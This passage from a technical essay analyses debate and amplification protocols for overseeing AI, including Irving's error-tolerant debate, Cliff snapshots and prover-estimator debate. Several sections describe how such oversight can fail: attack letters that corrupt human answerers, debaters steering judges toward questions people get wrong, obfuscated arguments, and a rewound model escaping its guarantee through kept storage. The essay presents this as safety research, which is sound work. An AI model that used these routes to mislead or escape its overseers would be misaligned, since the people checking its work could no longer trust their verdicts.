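All of this depends on the simplest questions being safe, and Christiano proposed testing that by brute force. He estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. People trying to find attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would turn up in random questions. He concluded that it would be easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack, and said he would be surprised if they contained one that worked on a careful, well-briefed researcher. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and unsafe with 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

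These figures are estimates, not the results of a search, and a search would establish less than they suggest. A search of 10⁸ draws has a 37% chance of missing an attack that comes up on average once in 10⁸ draws. People could not search much further, because one person writing 200,000 questions a year would need 5 × 10²⁴ years to write 10³⁰ questions.

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, worked out roughly how much a person could see under each limit.

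| What the person sees | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a list of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Grey pixels in 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The question "Were kidney results similar in the two groups?" has eight words, so it would fit within the safer limit, but the two columns of results would not.

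AI systems have since become very good at changing people's minds in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Some talked to an AI system and others to a human, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters moved them by 8.3. The debaters' figure rose to 9.7 after eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had out-persuaded them. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about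 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the experimenters held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This somewhat supports Christiano's idea that people are safer when they see less, but the experimenters changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered.

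The study does not show whether ten-word questions are safe. The restricted AI still moved opinions by roughly ten points, but it sent each person about six messages of 55 words, or 350 words in all. That is nine times the amount of text that already made Christiano uneasy. Each participant also read all of the AI's messages, whereas meta-execution would spread the pieces over many copies. The participants were volunteers from an online survey panel and had no special preparation. The study also measured something milder than an attack, since changing somebody's mind about a policy is very different from making them sabotage a group.

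Two of its other results are discouraging for this remedy. Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If five such people had separate conversations and then voted, the majority would still support it 46% of the time. (Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, but an answerer replies straight away.)

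The other result is that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People could also barely tell when their partner was making things up. Suppose the drug company's letter contains 37 claims, about as many as the unrestricted AI made in a conversation. Meta-execution could send each claim to a different copy of the pharmacist. If each copy finds its own claim plausible and can't check it, the copy at the top will hear that 37 points favour the new rule. The letter may then persuade that copy even though no copy has read the whole letter.

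### What people lose when they see less

Saunders named two versions of the answerer that readers of Christiano's work tended to confuse. A *high-bandwidth* overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever they can, in ordinary language, and mainly has to try to be helpful. A *low-bandwidth* overseer may see only inputs from a fixed, finite list, both in the original question and in the replies they receive, and passes everything else along without looking at it.

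With high bandwidth, one corrupted copy can pass the attack on to the rest, and the more copies a question needs, the more likely it is that one becomes corrupted. With low bandwidth, a developer could in principle write down the person's answer to every input on the list and have the group consult that table instead of the person. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a huge number of look-ups in such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth people could do it.

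With the table, the definition of a good answerer is much less demanding, because it only has to cover the entries rather than everything a person might say or do. But somebody still has to decide what makes an entry good, and an entry that looks sensible by itself may be a bad step in a longer procedure. For example, a group might ask what the user wants and end up pursuing its own description of those wants.

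Saunders therefore thinks that low bandwidth requires people to do much of the hard work before training. They would have to know how to break tasks into tiny pieces while keeping the group corrigible (open to correction), which first requires a clearer idea of what corrigibility is. They would also need an explicit method for tackling philosophical questions. A high-bandwidth overseer might not need one, because a sensible person who reads a good summary can often make a good decision without a theory of decisions. Saunders describes the low-bandwidth version as people working out how to reason explicitly and an AI system then learning the result, rather than an AI system learning to reason as people do.

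High-bandwidth oversight is easier to understand, and developers could try some form of it today, but Christiano thought low-bandwidth oversight was the most likely to work. People can easily credit a single approach with the advantages of both. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach after separating the two versions.

Small inputs also keep people from using abilities they can't put into words, as with the translator who needs to see a whole sentence. Christiano, however, played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows, and he thought the honest debater could win quite easily. One debater says the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then says that two lines meet at a certain angle where the left ear should be. The claims get smaller until the judge looks at a single pixel. Wei Dai replied that this works only for differences people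 can explain. Most people can tell apart photographs of two similar faces without being able to say how, so they would have no smaller claims to argue about.

Dai also suggested combining the two versions. A high-bandwidth group, which would be cleverer than any one person, could design the table for a low-bandwidth group and then stop work. But a corrupted group could hide an attack in its design, and the attack might corrupt the people who check it. Saunders replied that a group of 10²⁰ answerers might be likely to fail while a group of 10¹⁵ was not, and that the smaller group might be enough to produce a good design. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how large a group would have to be.

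### Attacks on the group as a whole

Protecting each person does not necessarily protect the group. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says that a team may behave badly on some exotic inputs even if no member ever sees anything exotic.

One critic explained how this could happen. Meta-execution can carry out any computation, as Hubinger's clerks could, and a group that is useful for general questions probably can too. An attacker could then write a letter that the group ends up treating as a program. Every answerer would keep cooperating and follow a small rule correctly, but the letter would still determine what the group recommends. Similarly, attackers who can't add their own code to a computer can take it over by making it run fragments of its existing code in a different order. Saunders added that small inputs make such a letter harder to catch, because no one sees enough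 of it to become suspicious. The hospital's pharmacist might throw away a strange letter after reading one page, but a thousand copies of the pharmacist who each see one word would have no reason to.

Christiano later added a note to his original proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible but that meta-execution now clearly could not work on its own. He didn't explain there what had changed his mind or what would have to be added. A commenter who later searched the forum where he had published the proposal found only one passing mention of either idea in the previous three years.

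## Assuming only that a small share of answers is wrong

Christiano's remedy works only if people behave well on every question simple enough to be put to them. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the first paper on debate, suggests a weaker assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. He supposes that people are wrong about some questions, but not too many, and that nobody knows which ones.

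Irving treats the answerer as a human oracle,

H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. The same pharmacist may therefore answer a question with "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth time. His assumption about H, which he calls claim G, is:

H is wrong on at most a share ε of questions x drawn from μ.

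Here μ is a distribution over questions, and ε is the error bound. If μ gives equal weight to a million questions and ε is 1%, H can be wrong about up to 10,000 of them. Claim G thus quantifies the "good human input" that the safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumes.

Because H answers partly at random, anyone using the claim has to decide when H counts as wrong on a question. One natural rule is to count H as wrong when H's most likely answer is wrong, since pooling several answers removes occasional slips but leaves systematic errors. As an example of a systematic error, Irving has noted elsewhere that people tend to be too hopeful about new safety schemes. This matters because many organisations want to use this kind of oversight for AI systems that do safety research.

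The cause of a wrong answer makes no difference to claim G. A pharmacist's wrong answers count toward the same limit whether the pharmacist lied, didn't know how kidneys affect a drug, or had just read an attack. A single limit on the share of wrong answers therefore replaces "cooperative", "intelligent" and "reasonable".

### A debater who can overwrite the human

Theories of debate usually start from a long procedure that consults H at many points. Running the whole procedure would give a safe answer but take too much work, so the debaters argue about what the answer would be and the human checks only a small part. If H makes systematic errors, the full procedure has to avoid them by using different questions. Irving thinks this is a lot to demand, so he starts instead from a procedure that would be safe if H made no errors, and adds a rule to the debate to handle H's errors.

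In his version, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a classifier R, which returns 1 for each question he rejects and 0 for the rest. He can reject only a small share of questions:

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Whenever the debate consults H on a rejected question, Bob can replace H's answer with anything he likes, whether or not it is true.

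Suppose that claim G holds and Alice's statement is false. H is wrong on at most an ε share of questions under μ, so Bob can reject exactly those and write in the right answers. Alice then in effect faces a perfect human, and loses. Irving concludes that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any ε share of questions.

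Bob can also use the rule dishonestly to defeat true statements, so a loss for Alice doesn't show that her statement is false. The hospital could hold a second debate in which Alice defends the opposite statement, and treat the matter as undecided if she loses both.

The result is less clear for debaters with limited computing power, because Bob can then use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. If the pharmacist misreads every table that lists the control group second, Bob can describe the mistakes in a sentence, but if they follow no pattern, he may be unable to describe them.

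### Three steps, or four separate lines

Suppose μ gives equal weight to 300 questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite three answers.

Alice first argues that the new dosing rule is safer because the trial's groups were comparable, the difference in bleeds was too large to be due to chance, and the hospital's patients resemble those in the trial. Her argument needs all three steps, so Bob wins by overwriting one answer, even if the pharmacists got all three right.

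Alice then tries again with four lines of evidence: the trial, the hospital's own records, a national register of bleeds, and a laboratory study. Each line has three steps, and any one line would prove her statement on its own. Bob can break a line by overwriting one of its steps, but he can break only three lines, so Alice wins with the fourth. Her win is also good evidence, because if H is wrong on at most three questions and the lines share no questions, at least one line contains no mistakes.

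The lines must be separate, though. If all four rely on the same answer about how to measure kidney function, Bob only needs to overwrite that answer.

Arguments that work by counting evidence can be fragile or robust too. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that people would accept if most of the published papers supported it. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers do, a single wrong answer can reverse the result. If she says that two thirds of them do, 17 answers would have to change. (In their own protocol, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.)

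Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation ε-robust if changing an ε share of the oracle's answers never changes the output, though they leave open which real tasks qualify. They measure ε over the answers that the computation itself uses, so if Alice's argument uses twelve answers and ε is 10%, Bob can change one of them. Irving measures ε over μ, which may cover far more than one debate. If μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob can change all twelve of Alice's answers and 9,988 others.

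### A share of which questions?

Irving points out that μ could be the *natural* distribution of questions that people normally receive, or the very different *induced* distribution of questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned to play well.

Suppose there are a million ordinary questions, all equally likely, and H is wrong on 8,000 of them. If ε is 1%, claim G holds. During training, the debaters learn to steer every debate towards 5,000 questions on which people are easy to mislead. All 5,000 could be among the 8,000 that H gets wrong. H would then be wrong in every debate, even though H is right on 99.2% of ordinary questions and claim G still holds for them.

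The effect on the debate depends on how the developers measure the human's errors and Bob's limit.

| Human's errors measured on | Bob's limit measured on | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions | Bob can reject every question that comes up, so Alice can never win |
| Ordinary questions | Debate questions | Bob can reject only 1% of the questions that come up, so Alice can win with false statements |
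| Debate questions | Debate questions | Claim G is false, because H is wrong every time |

The first row is safe but useless. The second is dangerous, and developers could easily end up there by testing people on ordinary questions and then writing Bob's limit into the debate software. The third gives an accurate warning if someone tests people on the questions that debates produce.

Debaters could drift towards such questions without anyone intending it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the work. One reason is that human judgement is systematically flawed on many of the research tasks.

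Developers may not know the natural distribution, but they can always find out the induced one by watching the trained debaters. The induced distribution changes as training continues, so an error rate measured earlier in training may be out of date.

A limit on steering would let developers draw conclusions about debates from tests on ordinary questions. Let ν be the induced distribution, and suppose that no question is more than k times as likely in a debate as in ordinary work, so that ν(x) ≤ k × μ(x) for every x. If E is the set of questions on which H is wrong, then

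Pr(H is wrong in a debate) = Σ ν(x) ≤ k × Σ μ(x) ≤ kε,

where both sums run over the questions in E. In the example, each of the 5,000 questions is 200 times as likely in a debate as in ordinary work. The bound is therefore 200 × 1% = 200%, which rules nothing out. If k were 5, H would be wrong on at most 5% of debate questions.

Even 5% may be too many, because if Alice needs twelve answers, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 12 × 5% = 60%. Keeping this chance below 10% with the same k would require people to be wrong on no more than about one ordinary question in 600.

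Developers can estimate k without knowing the right answers, but they can't count how often each individual question occurs, so they would have to sort questions into types and compare how often each type occurs. That comparison could miss differences within a type. For example, tables of kidney results might be no more common in debates than on the wards, yet the debaters might choose mostly the badly laid-out ones. A strict limit on k would also hinder useful work, because splitting a hard question produces small, odd questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

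A more direct approach would let a debater block questions that exploit a systematic human bias. UK AISI says it is an open problem whether a newer form of debate could do this.

### A saved copy called Cliff

Bob cannot write out his whole set of rejected questions. By Saunders's estimate, there are about 10³⁰ typical English texts of 38 words, and Bob would need to mark each one "accept" or "reject". Irving therefore proposes using a saved copy of Bob as the classifier:

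1. The debaters receive the main question, such as whether the new dosing rule is safer.
2. The developers save a copy of Bob in his current state and call it Cliff. To find out whether Bob rejects a smaller question, they ask Cliff, and afterwards they restore Cliff to the saved state.
3. They draw questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob hold the debate, and Bob can overwrite H's answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

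The third step is easy if developers can sample from μ. Out of 10,000 sampled questions, a copy that rejects 1% will reject about 100, and one that rejects 2% will reject about 200.

Restoring Cliff after each question matters because a copy with a memory could reject few questions during the check and many more during the debate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same operation to let a verifier question an AI model it doesn't trust. Once restored, the model cannot tailor its next answer to questions it has answered since the save. Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the model has storage that isn't restored with it. A Cliff that could write notes to a file would have such storage.

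Alice and Bob both continue from the state in which the developers saved Cliff, so they should be able to predict which questions Cliff will reject. Alice can then look for an argument that avoids them.

The developers save the copy before Alice has made any argument, so Cliff must already have a sensible policy for every line of evidence she might use. Irving says this could be very hard, and the problem remains unsolved. He suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves from the main question to smaller ones, but he isn't sure how, because the human can face the same question in different parts of a debate. For example, the questions about harm and about workload might both lead to "Do nurses read kidney results correctly?" If Bob divided his allowance between the two parts and rejected this question in only one of them, the debate would contain two answers to it.

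### Setting a number that nobody can check

Irving wants assumptions about humans that are plausible in advance, that experiments can verify, and that lead to good theory. In a comment on his post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when nobody knows the true answers to many of the questions that matter.

Irving gave two replies. The first was that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on a larger, more expert team with more time. If they also know μ, which he admits is hard, they can learn something about ε by comparing those answers with the ordinary ones.

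This would catch mistakes that come from haste or ignorance. Suppose a panel of statisticians rechecks 1,000 of the pharmacists' answers and disagrees with eight. The hospital might put the error rate at 0.8%. But if the statisticians and the pharmacists share a mistaken belief that affects another 20 answers, the true rate is 2.8%, and the comparison won't show it. Claim G was meant to cover shared mistakes like these.

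Irving's second reply was that developers could set ε as high as possible while keeping the system useful. They would choose a field, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the system stopped making progress in it, and then lower ε slightly. A larger ε lets Bob overwrite more answers, so the highest workable value gives the most protection. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing", but he expects developers to have to set many safety parameters this way. The method doesn't show that claim G is true. If debates about dosing become useless once ε passes 2%, the hospital will set ε just below 2% even if the pharmacists are wrong 5% of the time.

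Dai's other objection was an analogy that replaces the human with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. The debate is about whether one program, T, stops, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. If Alice can't settle the question herself, she has to rely on the oracle. But only a tiny fraction of programs have any bearing on T, so Bob can reject every one of them. Alice then can't win, even though the oracle is never wrong.

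Dai asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the main question, as Dai had assumed. He does, since the developers save Cliff only after the debaters have received the question. Irving's replies discuss how to set ε but don't address the analogy.

Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, but the dosing debate has the same problem whenever μ is broad. Suppose 2,000 of the million ordinary questions, or 0.2%, concern blood thinners. Bob can then reject them all. If the hospital restricted μ to those 2,000 questions, Bob's allowance would fall to 20 answers at the same ε. Alice could then win with 21 separate lines of evidence, which is a lot but no longer hopeless. But the hospital would need new evidence for claim G, because pharmacists who are wrong on 1% of all questions could be wrong on every question about blood thinners.

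Another commenter thought that any single error rate was too crude. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or under someone's influence, and the rate also depends on the person and the task. Some of these causes produce scattered errors, while manipulation can push errors in a chosen direction. Claim G can cover part of this objection, since a manipulative message can count as part of the question. Tiredness is harder to cover because H has no input for the time of day, and a pharmacist who is right about a table at nine in the morning may be wrong about it at midnight.

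### What counts as wrong

Claim G requires only that H's answers match the right answers often enough, so it does not describe how a good answerer thinks. It may still rely on a definition of good judgement, depending on what makes an answer right.

Let t be any function that assigns one right answer to each question. If H differs from t on at most an ε share of questions, and the full procedure would be safe with t's answers, the argument for Bob's rule works without anyone specifying t. The second condition is a substantial assumption, because the pharmacist who asked about harm and workload separately could get right answers to both questions and still miss the nurses' mistakes with the weakest patients. Irving has made the related point that systematic human bias can make the full procedure unsafe before anyone trains a debater to shorten it.

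A tester needs to know only some of t's values. If the question is whether two groups had similar kidney function, the tester can check a few hundred old tables against the patients' records. If people make no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen questions, the tester can be about 95% confident that their error rate is below 1%. This requires competence with tables but no theory of judgement. For such questions, claim G is much easier to state and test than a definition of "reasonable". This counts against Shimi's view that formalising good answerers is as hard as formalising good judgement.

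On questions of value, it isn't clear what t should be. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If the pharmacists' own answer determines how many clots a bleed is worth, they can't be wrong about it, so claim G holds for that question however carelessly they answer. The paper's own model avoids this by fixing the truth of each statement independently of what the human or the AI believes, and it excludes statements with no definite truth value.

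Defining a wrong answer as one that differs from the pharmacist's considered judgement would keep questions of value, but it risks circularity. HCH was meant to make considered judgement precise, and it gives good answers only if the person inside it is a good answerer.

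## Debate protocols that ask less of the human judge

Irving's rule lets a debater overwrite some of the human's answers. Other researchers keep the answers as given but try to reduce how many are needed, so that a person can check a very long argument by answering a few small questions. They also treat the person as an oracle, but most of the conditions in their theorems apply to the arguments that debaters may use rather than to the oracle.

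### One disputed step

The original debate theorem assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They call their protocol doubly efficient because the honest debater and the judge both do a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time.

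Suppose the hospital's written procedure for reviewing 500 studies of the blood thinner includes an instruction to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its method. Following that instruction takes 500 judgements. In the simplest version of the protocol, Alice writes down every step, including what she expects the pharmacist to say about each study, and the pharmacist judges only the step that Bob disputes.

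The proof assumes that the human gives one fixed answer to each question and that the debaters can predict these answers. It also assumes that a procedure consulting the human would settle the main question in a polynomial number of steps. Under these conditions, the honest debater always wins, and the human answers the same number of questions however long the procedure is.

The theorem requires the human's answers to be consistent, but they can be wrong. It defines the right answer as whatever the procedure would produce with the human's answers, just as correctness is "defined by human judgement" in the paper's example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract. If the pharmacist wrongly believes that every small trial is flawed, the debate will reproduce the review that the pharmacist would have written after reading all 500 studies with that belief. A pharmacist who would call a study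 flawed in the morning and sound in the afternoon does not meet the consistency condition.

People take part only during the debaters' training. After that, developers trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. The pharmacist's standards then affect the hospital only through the debaters' predictions of them.

### How a small change in one answer can alter the result

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover people who answer partly at random, but for this they add a stability condition. Let M be the procedure, O the human oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every O′ and every main question,

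|Pr(M says yes with O) − Pr(M says yes with O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between O and O′ in the chance of a "yes" to any single question. K therefore limits how much the procedure can magnify a small change in the human's answers.

Suppose a procedure consists of asking one pharmacist whether the gap in kidney function is negligible and following the answer. If the chance of a "yes" falls from 51% to 49%, the result also changes by two percentage points, so K can be close to 1. If the procedure instead follows the majority of 10,001 pharmacists, the same drop in each one's chance of saying "yes" cuts the chance of a "yes" majority from about 98% to about 2%. The result changes by about 95 points, so K must be at least 48.

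Small changes can also add up across questions. If a recommendation needs a "yes" to 100 separate questions, and each "yes" becomes 99% likely instead of certain, the chance of the recommendation falls from 100% to 37%.

When Bob disputes a step in this version, the judge asks people the same question many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's prediction. In the paper's example, Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in one study. If the actual share is close enough to three quarters, she wins. Raters can disagree to any extent, provided that Alice can predict how much.

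With honest play, a true claim wins at least three times in five, and a false claim wins at most twice in five. Repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of human answers is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, though it does grow with K². With the paper's figures and K = 1, one dispute takes about 20 million answers. Proofs often use larger constants than they need, and a computer-checked version of this theorem uses different ones. But the judge has to notice when Alice's figure is wrong by 1/600, and measuring opinion that precisely takes hundreds of thousands of answers when people are evenly divided.

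There is also a limit to how little a judge can read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if the right verdict depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. For a million bits, that is about 20, and choosing at random what to read reduces the number by only about three at most. However, this judge only checks elementary logic, and the paper leaves open how questions that need human judgement would affect the total.

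### A flaw that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the complete argument, in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. A recursive debate, like the one about counting primes, is much shorter because Alice explains only what Bob disputes. But it is vulnerable to the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can find the false one.

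In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) illustrate obfuscation with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run the quick test, so both know that she is wrong about at least one range. But Bob can't win, because he has no fast way to find a range that contains a factor.

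Suppose Alice splits a claim into ten pieces, splits each of those into ten, and so on for six levels, and only one of the final million pieces is false. If Bob guesses at every level, he reaches the false piece in one debate out of a million. Even a judge who answered the last question correctly in every debate would declare Alice the winner in nearly all of them. Christiano's rule for unchallenged statements also fails, since Bob may leave a statement unchallenged because he can't find the flaw. The problem also appeared in Barnes's experiments, although nobody had designed them to produce it.

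### Letting Bob be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each piece is to be true:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they go together.
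4. If Bob's new figures imply a different probability for the larger claim, Alice gains if it moved in the direction she predicted and loses if it moved the other way.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 until they reach a question for the human.

The human's answer then settles the last bet. Suppose Bob gives a 60% chance that two groups of patients had similar kidney function, and Alice says this is too low. If the human says yes, she gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and if the human says no, she loses 0.6. She gains on average only if she knows something Bob's figure leaves out.

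Bob can now deal with an obfuscated argument. If Alice splits a false claim into ten pieces, one of which is false, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it, so he gives each piece a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his view that the main claim is false, and Alice can't exploit them much because she doesn't know which piece is false either.

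But Bob can say the same thing about an honest argument. If all ten pieces are true and the claim needs all of them, he is completely wrong about the claim but only ten points wrong about each piece. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both, and an honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable.

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each of its smaller answers changes with a probability of at most ε,

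Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

This must hold for every ε and every way the changes might go together. The table gives the smallest possible ρ for four arguments about the new dosing rule.

| Alice's argument | Fewest changes that overturn it | Smallest ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 steps must hold | 1 | 12 |
| 50 of 99 studies favour the rule, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 studies favour the rule, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 |
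| Any one of four lines of evidence is enough, and each has three steps | 4 | 3 |

In the third row, someone can overturn the majority by reversing 17 of the 66 favourable studies, chosen at random. Each of the 66 then has a 17/66 chance of changing, or about 26%, and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 66/17. In the last row, they can reverse one random step in each line, so every step has a one-in-three chance of changing and ρ is 3, the same as for a single line of three steps. Extra lines of evidence help Alice when Bob can overwrite only a few answers, as under Irving's rule, but they don't lower ρ.

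Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when people's judgements are fuzzy, because a conclusion that depends on many imprecise answers being exactly right deserves suspicion. Their theorem does not include fuzzy judgements, though. The human in it gives one fixed answer to each question, which counts as correct, and Bob is the one who is uncertain.

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. The definition limited changes in the probability of each piece given the others, when it should have limited changes in each piece's overall probability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake.

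### A guarantee that depends on who moves first

With a stable argument whose pieces she can all answer, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. No strategy of Bob's can prevent this. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is weaker. For every strategy she might use, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward close to

Pr(Alice answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹.

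Bob's reply may depend on Alice's strategy, so the result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. A *dominant strategy*, by contrast, is best whatever the other player does. During training, Bob's old reply may stop working whenever Alice changes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

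The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the hospital would still not know whether the dosing rule was among those Alice got wrong. If the conditions hold, Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5e of the questions correctly, where the developers choose e. Setting e to 1% gives more than 95%. But the conditions then allow Alice to lack a stable argument on at most a share e/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, which is one in 25,600 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. The same limit applies to questions with pieces she can't answer.

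Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if each claim has few pieces. The bound on his work contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of pieces. This factor is 512 for three pieces, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for the 99 studies in the table. Alice would have to group the studies into a few larger claims, which could change ρ.

If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she will usually lose. The authors accept this because the protocol then errs on the side of rejecting claims. The protocol would therefore reject some good hospital rules because nobody could find a stable enough argument for them.

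### Checking a random piece

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that makes honesty a dominant strategy again and gives a guarantee for each question. They measure an argument's fractional block sensitivity (*sensitivity* for short), which equals the smallest ρ in the table.

Alice splits her claim into pieces and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim under a rule everyone accepted beforehand. Bob then calculates the argument's sensitivity. If it is above a limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one piece at random, and Alice must defend her answer by splitting that piece in the same way. After d rounds, the human judges a single small question.

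To calculate the sensitivity, Bob gives every piece i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. If reversing a set of Alice's answers would overturn her conclusion, the weights of those pieces must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this rule. Bob can give each of the 66 favourable studies a weight of 1/17, since the weights of any 17 then add up to 1. The total is 66/17, as before.

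Bob picks each piece with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her wrong answers would overturn it, so the pieces she is wrong about have a combined weight of at least 1. The total weight of all pieces is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. That piece is another false claim, so he can do the same with it. Over d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

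With ρ = 4 and d = 3, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie. If the hospital runs 293 debates, the chance of catching it is at least 99%. The human answers at most 293 small questions, whereas a complete check with 99 pieces at each level would require 970,299. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, not which pieces are false, so an obfuscated argument gives Alice no advantage.

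An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every piece and keep the sensitivity within the limit at every level. A dishonest Alice faces the same risk whatever her strategy and whichever question she lies about. The proof assumes the same human as before, and that each question has one fixed answer that counts as correct.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is *instance-optimal*, meaning that for each particular question, no method can need substantially fewer consultations. An ordinary proof of optimality shows only that some questions are too hard for any faster method, so a faster method may still exist for others.

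They treat Bob and the judge as one checker who sees Alice's whole tree of claims and may put m questions to the human oracle. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, a checker who is wrong with probability at most e needs

m ≥ (1 − 2e) × ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error of 5%, that is at least 58 questions. This many are needed because any plan for choosing the questions rarely checks some set of human answers that would overturn the conclusion if reversed. The checker therefore can't reliably tell the true case from the false one.

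The count includes every time Bob predicts what the human would say, so it does not mean that a person must answer 58 questions. The proof also assumes that the small questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, because if every branch ended in the same question, one answer would settle all of them.

The result assumes that the human is a black box, so the only way to learn what the human thinks about a question is to ask. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress will require relaxing this assumption, though they think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like computer code. A regularity in the answers might be enough. If a pharmacist who considers a five-point gap in kidney function negligible always says the same about smaller gaps, one answer covers many tables. But someone would have to state and test that claim about how the pharmacist reasons. So far,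 these theorems have not included a definition of a reasonable human, and the lower bound suggests that going much further will require saying more about what one is.

### When the human's answers are right by definition

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* pointed out in September 2026 that such proofs treat human judgements as defining what is correct. The theorems remain valid because they concern only correctness in this sense. A hospital may want exactly this for questions of value, such as how many clots must be prevented to justify causing one bleed. On questions of fact, however, the guarantee may be weaker than the hospital expects, because it covers only the conclusion that the pharmacists' answers imply.

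An honest debater can also lose. Suppose Alice states the true facts in all 293 debates, and the pharmacists wrongly contradict her on 1% of the questions that reach them. She then has about a 95% chance of losing at least one debate. The hospital could count her losses instead of rejecting her after the first, but a liar might lose only 1.6% of the time. Telling Alice from the liar would take many more debates, and would be impossible if the pharmacists were wrong as often as the liar loses. Alice could avoid these losses by saying what the pharmacists believe, and training would reward her for it.

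The September paper's own theorems allow for human mistakes, though they concern a person who questions one AI system, with no opposing debater. Suppose a check would let a false claim through with probability at most q if the person did it perfectly, and that the person does it correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c × (1 − q).

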